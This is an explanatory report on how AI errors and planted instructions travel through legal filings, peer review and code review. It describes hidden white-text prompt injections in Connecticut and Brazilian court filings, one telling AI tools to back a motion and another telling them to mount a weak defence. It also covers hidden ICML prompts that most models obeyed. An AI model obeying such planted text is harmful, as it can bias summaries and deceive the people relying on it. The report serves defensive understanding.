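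A month after *Payne*, in *Henry County Schools v. Grant*, the Georgia Court of Appeals found at least one hallucinated case and several misquotations in another trial court order. The plaintiffs' lawyer had drafted the order. Berman reports in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* that the judges called it "regrettable" that the trial court hadn't noticed any of the errors.

### An outline that passed between two law firms

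In *Lacey v. State Farm*, the fake citations almost ended up in a court order. The case also provides the best record of what each person believed, because the lawyers had to explain themselves in sworn declarations. These are attached to a sanctions order filed in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025).

Two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented Jacquelyn Lacey in a dispute with her insurer. Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, was busy preparing for another trial, so he put together an outline for a brief and emailed it to K&L Gates. He had used Google's Gemini and two AI research tools sold to lawyers, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision, but didn't tell his colleagues.

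The K&L Gates associate who drafted the brief had once worked at Ellis George and trusted its standards. He believed that the citations in the outline were "already cite checked", and checked only the cases he had found himself. A K&L Gates partner reviewed the draft without checking the citations, presuming that they would be properly checked in the final steps before filing. Ellis George handled those steps, and Copeland assumed that K&L Gates had already done the check.

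Under its AI policy, K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using tools such as CoCounsel unless they had completed special training, and neither the associate nor the partner had access. AI-generated research still reached them in an email from a trusted colleague.

The brief went to Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge whom the court had appointed as special master to handle disputes over evidence. About nine of its 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases didn't exist. Wilner found the arguments persuasive, or at least intriguing, and looked up the cases on Westlaw to read more. He couldn't find one of them, and a long quotation from another wasn't in the decision.

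Wilner emailed the lawyers about these two problems. Within hours, they sent a revised brief that fixed both but still contained about half a dozen other errors. They described the two citations as "inadvertently included" and said nothing about AI. The K&L Gates partner later said he had been confident the problem was limited to what Wilner had flagged.

Wilner refused to consider any version of the brief, denied Lacey's lawyers the evidence they had asked for, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. He wrote that the brief had almost led to the "scarier outcome" of "including those bogus materials in a judicial order".

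Every reader in this case was a person, except for the AI tools that Copeland consulted. Copeland said he wasn't sure whether the tools had made the errors or he had miscopied their output. Wilner attributed the errors to AI. That seems right for a case that doesn't exist, but some of the wrong page numbers could well be Copeland's mistakes.

### Why nobody looked the cases up

Looking up a wholly invented case almost always exposes it, so the main risk was that nobody would look. Mixon calls the process "citation laundering". The next reader sees a court document instead of a Reddit post and assumes that someone has checked it.

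Several checks in a row are much weaker than they appear if everyone skips the same citations. Suppose, for illustration, that four people handle every citation and each looks up half. If they choose independently, only about 6% of the fake cases get past all four (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If all four skip the same half because those citations already appear in official-looking documents, 50% get past. In *Lacey*, the associate looked up his own cases but skipped the ones in the outline, and everyone after him skipped those too.

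The fake cases also tended to be cited for reasonable points. Lacey's lawyers told Wilner that one of the invented cases stood for a "correct proposition of law", and he accepted that the hallucinations were close to correct, though he thought this a weak excuse. A lawyer who reads a brief for its reasoning has no reason to question a false citation for a true statement. Singh and Pawar's models had a similar problem with figures that were wrong but believable.

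A quick search can mislead. In her defence, Bonar suggested searching online for "Teegarden marriage California", which would turn up a real case. But many false citations attach invented quotations or holdings to real cases, and a reader can catch these only by reading the decision. Of the nine or so bad citations in the *Lacey* brief, Lacey's lawyers found only two whose cases appeared not to exist. A program that checked only whether each case was real would have missed the rest.

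Cost may also matter. Bonar had no research subscription, and Stanford CIS found that 114 cases of lawyers caught with AI hallucinations overwhelmingly involved solo or small firms. Lawyers with fewer resources may check less, but it may also be that larger firms catch more of their errors before filing, or simply that there are a lot of small firms. However, the two firms in *Lacey* had plenty of staff and access to Westlaw.

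The order to produce a copy of *Twigg* finally exposed it. Until then, Bonar had been able to answer a challenge to the citation with more citations. A court could ask for a copy or a working link for every case in a proposed order, which would force the drafter to open each one but wouldn't prove that the drafter had read it.

### Software that reads court documents

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first well-known fake-citation case of this kind in the United States, the judge attached a copy of an invented decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to show what the lawyers had done. The copy had a watermark with a warning against citing it. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, still imported the full text of *Varghese* and added links to its citations, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Within a few days, both had replaced the text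 with an image and added disclaimers.

These databases now put a warning on decisions that discuss invented citations, and try not to link those citations. They have sometimes mistakenly linked a fake case to the real one with the same citation. A link from *Twigg* would lead to *People v. Mozingo*, which should at least make the reader suspicious. Lexis also plans to explain what is wrong with each suspected citation, such as whether the whole case is fictional or only a quotation from it.

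The 2023 failure involved databases that collect and link court opinions. It shows how a fake citation could reach a language model, because many legal AI tools search court decisions before they answer, but it doesn't show how a model would treat a fake citation in a filing. A legal AI tool could find a signed order that relied on an invented case and repeat the case, citing the real order as its source. The warnings help with decisions that somebody has already identified, but an order like the one about Kyra would have carried no warning before the appeal.

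Tools built for lawyers make mistakes even when they haven't drawn on such an order. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research tools that look up sources. Those rates are probably out of date, but the problem hasn't gone away. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, and the appeals court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Vaquill, a company that sells access to legal data, quotes the warning in its guide to hallucination cases.

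In June 2026, a judge removed lawyers from a case after finding that both sides had been using AI (Amir, 2026, *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*). When both sides use AI, one may paste the other's AI-written brief into its own tool and ask for a reply. That tool may check the citations or argue against a case that doesn't exist, depending on whether it can look them up and whether anyone has told it to.

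California requires any court that permits generative AI to adopt a policy under which judges and staff take reasonable steps to verify its output. The rule covers AI use in general and doesn't specify which products courts use to read filings. According to the opinions and orders in *Torres Campos*, *Payne*, *Shahid* and *Lacey*, people found the fake cases. None describes a court using AI to read the filings, so they don't show whether such a tool would have caught *Twigg* or repeated it.

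### How many cases courts have found

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of court decisions that deal with AI hallucinations in filings. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported an estimated 712 decisions on the list in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* listed 1,455 by May 2026. Vaquill found 2,184 on 12 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States, so the list had tripled in less than ten months.

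Of the American entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 in 2026 by mid-October. The model that wrote the text usually remains unknown even after a judge has investigated, since the database lists the AI tool only as "implied" or "unidentified" for 466 of the 587 (79%).

The list includes warnings as well as punishments, and some of its growth may come from judges looking harder for fake citations. It covers only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Charlotin says it doesn't track all fake citations. If both sides and the judge miss an invented case and nobody appeals, the list won't include it. The count therefore can't show what share of fake citations go undetected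 or how many are in signed orders.

### Rules for the first mistake and rules for its spread

In the 2026 article *The Invisible Ripple Effect*, the legal scholar Haber argues that the law focuses too much on the first mistake and too little on what happens next. Haber's "ripple effect" occurs when an AI error enters professional documents, gets reused, and gains authority until people can't tell it from real knowledge. Haber says that the EU's AI Act is aimed mainly at institutions and generally leaves out individual professionals who use consumer chatbots, and that professional liability rules were written for human errors.

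Haber proposes acting at five stages. Prevention means stopping flawed output at the source, and containment means intercepting it before a professional adopts it. Control covers how professionals build AI output into their work. Mitigation means correcting decisions that an error has already influenced, and resilience means preparing institutions for new kinds of error. In the dog case, containment could have meant checking the citations before the lawyers filed them, and mitigation would have meant correcting the order.

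Haber's claim that hallucinations increase as models improve is weakly supported. It relies on a news report from May 2025, and several newer models did better than an older one in the stroke-care test. The spread of errors through court opinions has limits. By June 2026, other courts had cited *Mata v. Avianca* more than 260 times, but UNC Law Library found only one that had cited the fake *Varghese* case, and that court cited it as a warning. However, *Varghese* is probably the most famous fake case in the world, so it is weak evidence about fake cases that nobody has noticed.

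The best argument against new rules, which Mixon makes forcefully, is that lawyers already have to check what they cite. A lawyer who cites a case has always vouched for its existence, however many documents the citation has passed through. Property law sometimes protects a buyer who relied in good faith on the apparent state of the record, but nothing similar protects a lawyer who relied on someone else's citation. On this view, one person looking up volume 34, page 926 would have stopped the error, and a new framework would add paperwork without making anyone check citations.

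Existing duties also require lawyers to deal with an error and its effects after it is made. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit said in *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026) that lawyers who learn of an error must "immediately alert the court and opposing counsel of the error and disclose its source". According to Vaquill, a federal court in Oregon held in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* that deleting fake cases while keeping the statements of law that rested on them did not count as a correction.

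This objection is right about who was at fault, since every lawyer in these cases had a duty to check. But Copeland said he had read the State Bar's guidance on AI before he sent the outline, so restating the duty would probably not have changed what he did. Requiring lawyers to state that they checked is more likely to work. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules to require filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited. A lawyer can still sign without checking, just as a doctor can click a confirmation box without checking, but the signature establishes who was responsible for the check, which the two firms in *Lacey* had left unclear.

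California's rules also had a gap concerning orders drafted by lawyers. Under the state's standard, judges who use generative AI should verify its output, including material "prepared on their behalf by others". Mixon reads this as covering orders that lawyers draft. The Court of Appeal read it more narrowly in a note it added to *Torres Campos* on 13 March 2026, the day Mixon's article appeared. In the version reprinted by the State Bar of California, the court says that the standard appears to apply only when judges or their own staff use AI, but adds that checking a lawyer's draft is equally important. The court had already recommended in its original opinion that the state consider rules for such drafts.

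Haber's argument is strongest on mitigation. The duty to check gave the Court of Appeal a reason to fine Bonar and hold Torres's lawyer responsible, but it didn't produce a new order, so the ruling on Kyra still rests on two cases that don't exist. In *Payne*, the court punished the lawyer and also corrected the error by having someone other than the lawyers rewrite the order. A court could correct the order in a case like *Torres Campos* without reopening the result, by upholding the decision and directing the lower court to strike the fake citations.

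## Hidden instructions in court filings and submitted papers

Bonar and the lawyers in *Lacey* passed on invented cases that they believed were real. Prompt injections can travel in the same kinds of documents, but people add them deliberately to influence a model. In 2026, courts in Connecticut and Brazil punished people for hiding such instructions in filings, and the organisers of two AI conferences hid instructions in papers they sent out for review.

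### Why a model can receive text that a person can't see

A PDF file stores the characters on each page along with their size, colour and position. A program displaying the page uses all of these, so tiny white letters on a white background are invisible. A program preparing the page for a language model often copies only the characters, called the text layer, without their size or colour, so the model receives the white letters as ordinary text.

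A document's text layer can differ from the visible page for legitimate reasons. Scanned documents often have invisible text behind the picture of the page, which lets people search the document or lets screen readers read it aloud to blind people.

The AI tool combines its developer's instructions, the user's request and the document into one sequence of tokens, with no firm boundary between instructions and material to assess. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana judge, warned in 2025 that a court's summarizing tool might therefore fail to distinguish a judge's standing order from directions hidden in a filing, according to Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings*.

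Whether a hidden instruction reaches the next model also depends on how a person carries the document. Uploading a PDF or copying all its text keeps an instruction written in white text, while printing and scanning the document usually removes it. Optical character recognition (OCR) works from a picture of the page, where letters exactly the same colour as the background are invisible. Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026) says that white text gets through whether a tool extracts the characters or uses OCR, which is right about extraction but generally wrong about OCR.

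### A Connecticut motion with white text

Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself, sued the New York Bariatric Group, alleging privacy violations and discrimination, among other claims. The court's chief clerk denied his request for a default, which is a finding against a party that hasn't responded as the rules require. On 24 July 2026, he filed a "Final and Conclusive Motion for Default". It contained instructions in tiny white type for any AI model reviewing the document to agree with the motion and help reverse the clerk's decision. A second filing that day contained a shorter version of the instructions.

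Judge Walter Spader found the hidden text after he noticed odd stretches of white space in the two filings, which he was reading on paper. If Elliott had fitted the same words between existing lines, the pages might have looked normal.

On 31 July, Spader ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him about concealed text. Elliott then hid a nonsense message in one filing, a greeting in another and a link to a SpongeBob video in a third. At the hearing on 4 August, he said he had been auditing the court as a "dutiful citizen", because some of its orders contained only the word "DENIED" and he wanted to know whether anyone was reading his filings. He said he had copied part of the instruction into the second filing by mistake and had meant the later messages as a joke. Spader didn't believe the explanation.

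In his decision of 6 August, Spader compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, in which one side contacts the judge without the other side's knowledge. He called it a "concealed communication to those who decide" or to the tools they use (Berman, 2026, *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*). He also wrote that having an automated agent secretly contact a juror during a trial would plainly be improper (Koebler, 2026, *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*).

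The comparison explains why the secrecy mattered, since a defendant can't answer an argument it can't see. It doesn't fully cover the risk to the defendant's own lawyers, who received the same files and might have asked an AI tool to summarize them. The hidden text would then have interfered with how they read the motion, without influencing the court. Spader addressed this separately, pointing out that the instruction was meant for any reader's AI tool.

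Connecticut had changed its court rules in June 2026 so that anyone who signs a filing vouches that they have checked AI-generated citations and evidence (Ward, 2026, *In the age of AI, litigators must read between the lines*). Those rules were a response to problems such as invented citations. They don't mention instructions planted for someone else's AI, so Spader relied on the court's inherent authority and on older duties of good faith and candour.

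He took away Elliott's right to file electronically, so Elliott must now bring every document to the clerk's office on paper. Elliott paid no fine, and his case continues. The law firm Alston & Bird says this prevents further prompt injections, which it calls an inherently digital tactic. Paper filing does stop white text, but a visible printed sentence addressed to an AI model would survive scanning. The judge and the defendant could read that sentence too, and Spader said Elliott had been free to address AI tools in visible words.

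There is no evidence that the hidden instruction affected any AI tool. Spader wrote that the court doesn't use AI to review filings, so the instruction had no effect on a ruling. It is unknown whether the defendant's lawyers ran the motion through an AI tool. The case shows that someone tried this and a court punished it, but not how often it works.

Elliott defended the supposed audit in an email to Koebler. He argued that either the court used no AI, in which case nobody would ever have found the instruction, or an AI system read it and confirmed what he wanted to know. He didn't account for the defendant's lawyers and their tools. He also didn't explain why the text asked for agreement with his motion, when a request for something harmless and recognizable, such as an unusual phrase, is enough to find out whether an AI is reading a document.

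### The same premise in one filing after another

Spader also criticized the visible part of Elliott's filings, writing that "pleading after pleading is generated with the same faulty initial premise" (quoted in *Invisible AI Prompts Trigger Court Sanctions*, Paganini, 2026). *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) summarizes the judge's explanation that AI tools tend to agree with their users, so a litigant who asks only for support gets it in fluent prose. When the argument then fails in court, he explained, the litigant concludes that the court acted improperly, not that the argument was wrong.

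A user's own mistake, repeated by a chatbot, may be a more common problem than white text, and it doesn't require any intent to deceive. Suppose a litigant wrongly believes that the clerk owes him a default and asks a chatbot to write the motion. The chatbot accepts the premise and supplies arguments for it. The court denies the motion, the litigant asks the chatbot how to challenge the denial, and the same premise goes into the next filing. Each document looks like new support for the claim, although the claim came from the litigant.

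Spader inferred his account from the filings, since a judge doesn't normally see a litigant's chats. He urged people who use these tools to ask them "to test a position as readily as to advance it", which is sensible advice whether or not his account is right.

### A Brazilian court's tool finds an instruction

Spader found no American decision on hidden instructions, so he cited a Brazilian one as an illustration and used Google's Gemini to translate it. The 3rd Labour Court of Parauapebas, in the state of Pará, issued that decision on 12 May 2026. Unlike Spader's court, the Brazilian court used AI to process filings.

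Two lawyers included white text in the first petition in a Brazilian labour case, instructing an AI model to contest the petition only superficially and to leave the supporting documents unchallenged. When a tool called Galileu processed the petition, it detected an attempt at manipulation and alerted the judge, according to a court statement in the AI Incident Database's *Report 7314* (2026). The regional labour court in Rio Grande do Sul developed Galileu, and Brazil's labour courts later adopted it nationally.

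The court's AI tool found the text, and Ward describes it as an instruction to that tool. But contesting a petition is the defendant's job, so the wording better fits a tool used by the defendant's lawyers. If they had asked an AI model to draft their response and it had followed the instruction, the result could have been a weak defence that looked complete.

Bush and Gray report that the court fined the two lawyers 10% of the value of the claim and referred them for discipline. In *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, Sagin puts the claim at R$842,500.87, so the fine was about R$84,250. Sagin, who chairs the AI commission of the bar association in Mato Grosso, calls the ruling Brazil's first public precedent for punishing lawyers over prompt injection.

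The law firm Jones Walker concludes that "Brazil had screening, and it held". The screening did work on a real filing, but one success doesn't establish a catch rate, because a court doesn't learn about the hidden instructions its tool misses. White text is also a fairly simple method. *Prompt Injection em Documentos Judiciais* (Alcântara, 2026) sorts attacks on court documents into three levels of sophistication, and a tool that stops a simple attack could fail against a more elaborate one.

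Other Brazilian courts have prepared for more attempts. In Minas Gerais, CIJMG's *O Fenômeno do Prompt Oculto como Nova Modalidade de Litigância de Má-Fé* (2026) warns judges about hidden prompts as a new form of bad-faith litigation and offers ways to identify, punish and prevent them. The state courts of Acre adopted that guidance in July, along with a security protocol from a federal regional court, in CIJAC's *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026* (2026).

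### Hidden prompts in papers under review

Journals and conferences ask researchers to review submitted papers. A reviewer who uploads a paper to a chatbot also carries any hidden text in the file to the model. In July 2025, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that researchers had hidden prompts in their manuscripts, under a headline that included the words "Positive review only". A reviewer who uploaded one of these manuscripts would have carried the prompt without knowing. Finding a prompt in a manuscript doesn't show that any chatbot obeyed it or that the paper received a better review.

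*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how the organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used the same method to catch reviewers who broke the conference's rules on AI. Policy A banned any use of language models in reviewing, while Policy B let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their reviews. ICML assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either.

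The organisers compiled a list of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. They then added text to the PDF, invisible to someone reading the page, that told a language model to include both phrases in its review. The number of possible pairs is:

170,000 × 169,999 ÷ 2 ≈ 14.4 billion

A reviewer might use one of the phrases by coincidence but would be extremely unlikely to use both. A person also checked every match, in case the reviewer had only mentioned finding the hidden text. The organisers estimated a one in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review.

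They found both phrases in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. That was about 1% of all reviews, so the share among Policy A reviews must have been higher. For 51 of these reviewers, more than half of their reviews contained both phrases. ICML removed those 51 from the reviewer pool and deleted all their reviews.

ICML also penalized the reviewers' own papers. Under the rules in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, ICML required every paper to have a nominated "reciprocal reviewer", so that people who submit work also help to assess it. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 held this role for papers still under consideration, and ICML rejected the 497 papers linked to them, about 2% of all submissions. Agarwal and colleagues originally linked the 497 papers to all 506 reviewers, but corrected their statement on 26 March.

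The count of 795 is a minimum. Reviewers could have removed the hidden text or reworded the chatbot's answer so that a phrase disappeared, and the method was public knowledge for almost the entire review period. Some chatbots would also have failed to follow the instruction. In the organisers' tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed it more than 80% of the time. If every reviewer who used a chatbot had used one that followed the instruction exactly 80% of the time and had pasted the answer unchanged, 795 matches would imply about 990 reviews written with a chatbot.

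Those models may be less willing to follow a harmful instruction than a harmless one. Adding a phrase to a review doesn't conflict with the user's request, but praising a bad paper or agreeing with an opponent's motion does. The 80% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often Elliott's text would have worked, but it does show that hidden text in a PDF regularly reached leading models in early 2026 and changed what they wrote.

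### Reviewers who found the prompts

The organisers of NeurIPS, another large AI conference, also hid prompts in the papers they sent to reviewers in 2026. They banned reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots because this breaches confidentiality, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026).

Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, sometimes converts papers from PDF to Word for reviewing, which makes some hidden prompts visible. When he found one, he assumed the paper's authors had put it there, flagged the paper and initially rejected it. He removed the flag only after finding a prompt in a second paper and reading about others on Reddit. The NeurIPS organisers say they tell any reviewer who reports a prompt not to penalize the paper, but a reviewer might reject the paper without asking them.

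Auer objects that setting a trap assumes bad faith and damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she was reviewing and in the conference's copy of her own paper. She thinks hidden prompts may catch some bad reviews but won't fix peer review's larger problems.

Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, told The Transmitter that researchers had shown it "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviewers pasting in AI-written reviews without any effort. The evidence from ICML supports him on accuracy, since the random pairs of phrases made false accusations very unlikely. That accuracy may not extend to NeurIPS, where the reported phrases included "The claims of the paper". Many people would write that unaided, so a match on one such phrase would prove little.

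Auer's experience is a stronger objection to the method than the argument about trust. Authors can't defend themselves against a suspicion they don't know about, and a careful reviewer may be the one who rejects a paper for containing hidden text. Organisers could reduce this risk by telling reviewers in advance that the conference adds hidden text. More reviewers would then avoid the trap, but the warning might also stop some from uploading papers.

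### Who knew about the hidden text

Elliott and the two Brazilian lawyers planted the text themselves. At ICML, the organisers planted it and the reviewers passed it to their chatbots. The reviewers presumably didn't know it was there, since anyone who had noticed the instruction would be unlikely to leave both phrases in the review.

| Place | Who planted the text | Who could carry it unknowingly | Known effect on a model |
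|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | The plaintiff | The defendant's lawyers | None |
| Parauapebas | Two lawyers | The defendant's lawyers | Galileu flagged it |
| ICML | The organisers | Reviewers | Models added the phrases to 795 reviews |

The ICML figures show that people unknowingly carried hidden instructions to a model during real work. The effect lasted through a second handover, when the reviewers pasted the chatbots' answers into their reviews. The organisers had chosen harmless phrases, so the cases don't show that a malicious instruction would have got through as easily. They also don't show what an AI system would have done with the finished reviews.

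A longer route begins when a chatbot reads a tampered web page. Suppose the tenant's chatbot looks up her landlord's website, where hidden text instructs AI models to describe deposits as non-refundable. The chatbot follows the instruction, and she pastes "your deposit is non-refundable" into the charity's form. A search of her message for hidden text would find nothing, because the instruction stayed on the website and the charity's tool received only the false sentence.

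In another version, the chatbot quotes the instruction in its answer and the tenant pastes that too. The charity's tool could then follow the instruction. The tenant could notice it, since it would now be in normal type, but she might miss it in a long answer that she hadn't read closely.

None of the incidents in Connecticut, in Brazil or at ICML followed this longer route. Their absence is only weak evidence that the route is rare, because the people at the end would see a wrong answer and have little reason to suspect a web page that someone else's chatbot had read. To trace the error, an investigator would need the first chat and a copy of the page as it was when the chatbot read it.

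Professionals can also pass on a hidden instruction in good faith, in a file somebody else wrote. Bush and Gray give the example of patent applications, in which lawyers routinely submit documents written by third parties. A competitor could hide an instruction in one of these to influence the AI tools that help assess the application. Bush and Gray describe this as a risk and don't report any actual cases. It would be unfair to treat such a lawyer like Elliott, although a court or patent office might still ask why nobody had checked the file.

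### Comparing the page with the text

The simplest defence against white text is to compare what a person can see with what the model will receive. A program can turn each page into an image, read it with OCR, and compare the result with the text layer. Any words that appear only in the text layer need an explanation. A person without special software can paste the whole document into a plain-text editor, where white letters turn black. Auer's conversion to Word did much the same by accident.

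Bush and Gray recommend such checks, but advise treating a mismatch as a reason to look more closely, because legitimate OCR and accessibility layers can also cause one. A firm could go further and give its AI tool only the words OCR recognizes in an image of the page, so that white text would never reach the model. But OCR makes mistakes, and a misread dose or date could do more harm in ordinary use than a rare hidden instruction.

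Neither approach stops a visible instruction that nobody reads, such as a sentence on page 180 of an exhibit. The lawyer may skip that page, but the model will still process it.

### Marking outside text and ranking instructions

Developers can also put markers around a document and tell the model to treat everything inside as material to analyse. Such markers helped in Panthi and colleagues' editing tasks, where the casual remarks made no request. But an attacker can word an instruction to sound like a command from the user, and Ye and colleagues found that the style of a text can influence a model more than its label. Markers may therefore work less well against planted instructions than against casual remarks.

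A related defence is to train models to rank instructions by source, with the developer's first, the user's second and anything in a document last. If a lawyer asks for a neutral summary of a filing that contains an instruction to take the plaintiff's side, the model should follow the lawyer. This ranking helps mainly when two instructions conflict. Hidden instructions to include a particular phrase in a review don't conflict with a reviewer's request for that review, so the model can follow both. This might partly explain why most of the models in ICML's tests complied so often.

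Techdirt reports that when lawyers tested hidden text on AI models, some quickly detected it and alerted the user, while others didn't. Alerting the user is more useful than silently ignoring the text, because the lawyer learns that the other side tried to interfere.

Bush and Gray say that no technique inside the model reliably stops every injection, which agrees with the National Cyber Security Centre's warning. They give no test results for the defences they recommend, so their list doesn't show which one prevents the most harm.

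### Limiting what the tool can do

Since some injections will succeed, Bush and Gray advise developers to restrict what an AI tool can access and do. They single out tools that combine access to private data, exposure to outside text and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these can prevent a hidden instruction from making the tool leak a client's files.

Jones Walker describes a flaw in vLex's legal AI tool. The tool displayed whatever its model produced, so a hidden instruction in a document could have led to the theft of a user's login details. A tool that shows only plain text and can't open links or send messages gives an attacker far fewer ways to exploit a hidden instruction.

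A stricter design keeps all outside text away from the model that decides on actions and has a person approve sensitive steps. This blocks the usual path for an injection, but it also rules out many jobs people want a model to do and can more than double the cost of running the system. Combining several weaker defences is more flexible, but each one adds expense and delay.

A lawyer's tool has to read the opponent's motion to summarize it, so a hidden instruction in the motion can bias the summary. A biased summary can do damage even if the tool can't send an email or open a file. The lawyer could require a quotation and page number for every point and check them against the visible text of the motion. That would expose a concession the defendant never made, but the lawyer would have to read the motion to find an argument the summary left out.

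## AI-written code and bug reports read by AI reviewers

A programmer can check code by running it, whereas a lawyer can check a summary only by going back to the motion. Many software projects also have an AI reviewer. A developer asks a model for some code, perhaps edits it, and submits it under their own name as a pull request, which is a proposal to add the change to the project. The AI reviewer comments on the pull request before a person reads it, or sometimes instead of a person. The developer has carried the code from one model to another, and unless they note the AI's help in the code's history, the reviewer may have no indication that a model wrote it.

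### Correct code with a wrong description

Suppose the legal advice charity wants its website to tell tenants when their tenancy ends. The charity's lawyers say that notice runs from the day the landlord receives the letter. A volunteer who doesn't know this asks a chatbot for the code and gets:

```
def end_date(letter_date, notice_days):
    """Notice runs from the date on the letter."""
    return letter_date + timedelta(days=notice_days)
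```

For a letter dated 1 March with 60 days' notice, the code returns 30 April, which matches its description. But if the letter arrives on 4 March, the tenancy ends on 3 May, and a tenant who moves out on 30 April still owes three days' rent.

The volunteer pastes the code and its description into a pull request. An AI reviewer that compares the two finds no mismatch and approves the change. Running a test may not help either. If the chatbot also wrote the test, the test probably checks that a letter dated 1 March gives 30 April, and the code passes.

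AI tools can notice when code does not match its comment, according to daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). Daniel Stenberg, who writes that blog and leads the curl software project, counts this among their advantages over older code analysers. Such a tool would catch a function that added 50 days when its description said 60. In the charity's case, the comment and the code agree, but both break a rule in a document the reviewer never received. The code would immediately fail a test written by one of the lawyers.

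### When the reviewer makes the same mistakes

A reviewer could still question the description if it had learned that notice periods often start on receipt. It is less likely to do so if it would have made the same assumption as the chatbot. Correlated errors therefore matter for code review, as does the choice of reviewing model.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that both get wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and four options per question, pairs of models did so 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

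Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about seven percentage points on the larger leaderboard and two on the smaller. This is a small part of the total agreement, so switching to another company's model removes only some of the overlap. More accurate models also shared more errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed.

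Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such questions were rare in a test of over 12,000, but they would make up a larger share of the few that the best models miss. This might explain part of the extra agreement among accurate models.

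The 60% leaves out every question that only one of the models got wrong, so it also doesn't mean that one model would miss 60% of another's errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that includes those questions. Each model answers every question five times, so any two models have 25 pairs of answers per question. The measure drops the pairs in which both answers are right and gives the share of the rest in which both models chose the same wrong answer. A pair with one right answer lowers the score, as it should, because the model that was right could have corrected the other.

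For a reviewer that solves the problem itself and compares the results, the calculation is:

share missed = share of the author's errors where the reviewer is also wrong × share of those where both made the same mistake

The table applies this to a reviewer that catches 60% of errors in general. The figures are invented, except for the 60% match in the first row, which comes from the smaller leaderboard.

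| Who wrote the code | Reviewer is also wrong | Same mistake | Missed | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mix of other models | 67% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| A model from the reviewer's own family | 80% | 90% | 72% | 28% |

A company that chose this reviewer for its 60% score and used it on code written by a model from the same family would catch less than half the errors it expected to. The match could be lower for real code, which can go wrong in far more than three ways, or higher when the mistake is a natural assumption, such as counting from the date on the letter.

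### False alarms and favouritism

Kim and colleagues also used the best model from each company as a judge, which marked an answer correct if it matched the judge's own. The judges overrated weaker models, and in some cases they overrated those from their own company the most. They underrated stronger models because they marked right answers wrong when their own answers were wrong, which in code review means rejecting good code.

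*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models with three kinds of prompt and found that they frequently judged correct code as failing to meet its requirements. Changing the prompt could reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other.

False alarms matter more when most of the code is fine. Suppose 10 of 100 changes contain an error, and the AI reviewer catches 6 of them but also objects to 18 of the 90 correct changes. Three-quarters of its objections are false. A developer may start to ignore the objections, or paste each one back into the chatbot and ask for a fix, which can break code that worked.

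A model might also be too generous to its own code. To measure this, *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) compares the number of programs a model approves with the number that pass their tests. A positive difference means that the model is too generous. The difference can be zero even when the verdicts are wrong, for example if a model approves five failing programs and rejects five working ones. Even a reviewer with no favouritism can miss errors that it would have made itself.

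### Teams that test less

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested reviewers that were copies of the model that wrote the code. In one task, AI agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They couldn't meet both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14.

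Either a single agent wrote a program to detect sepsis, or a manager divided the work among eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the team's program caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less for two other models. The second task was to build a news recommender that limited misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. So a model's record when working alone, or in a team on another task, is a poor guide to how safe its next team will be.

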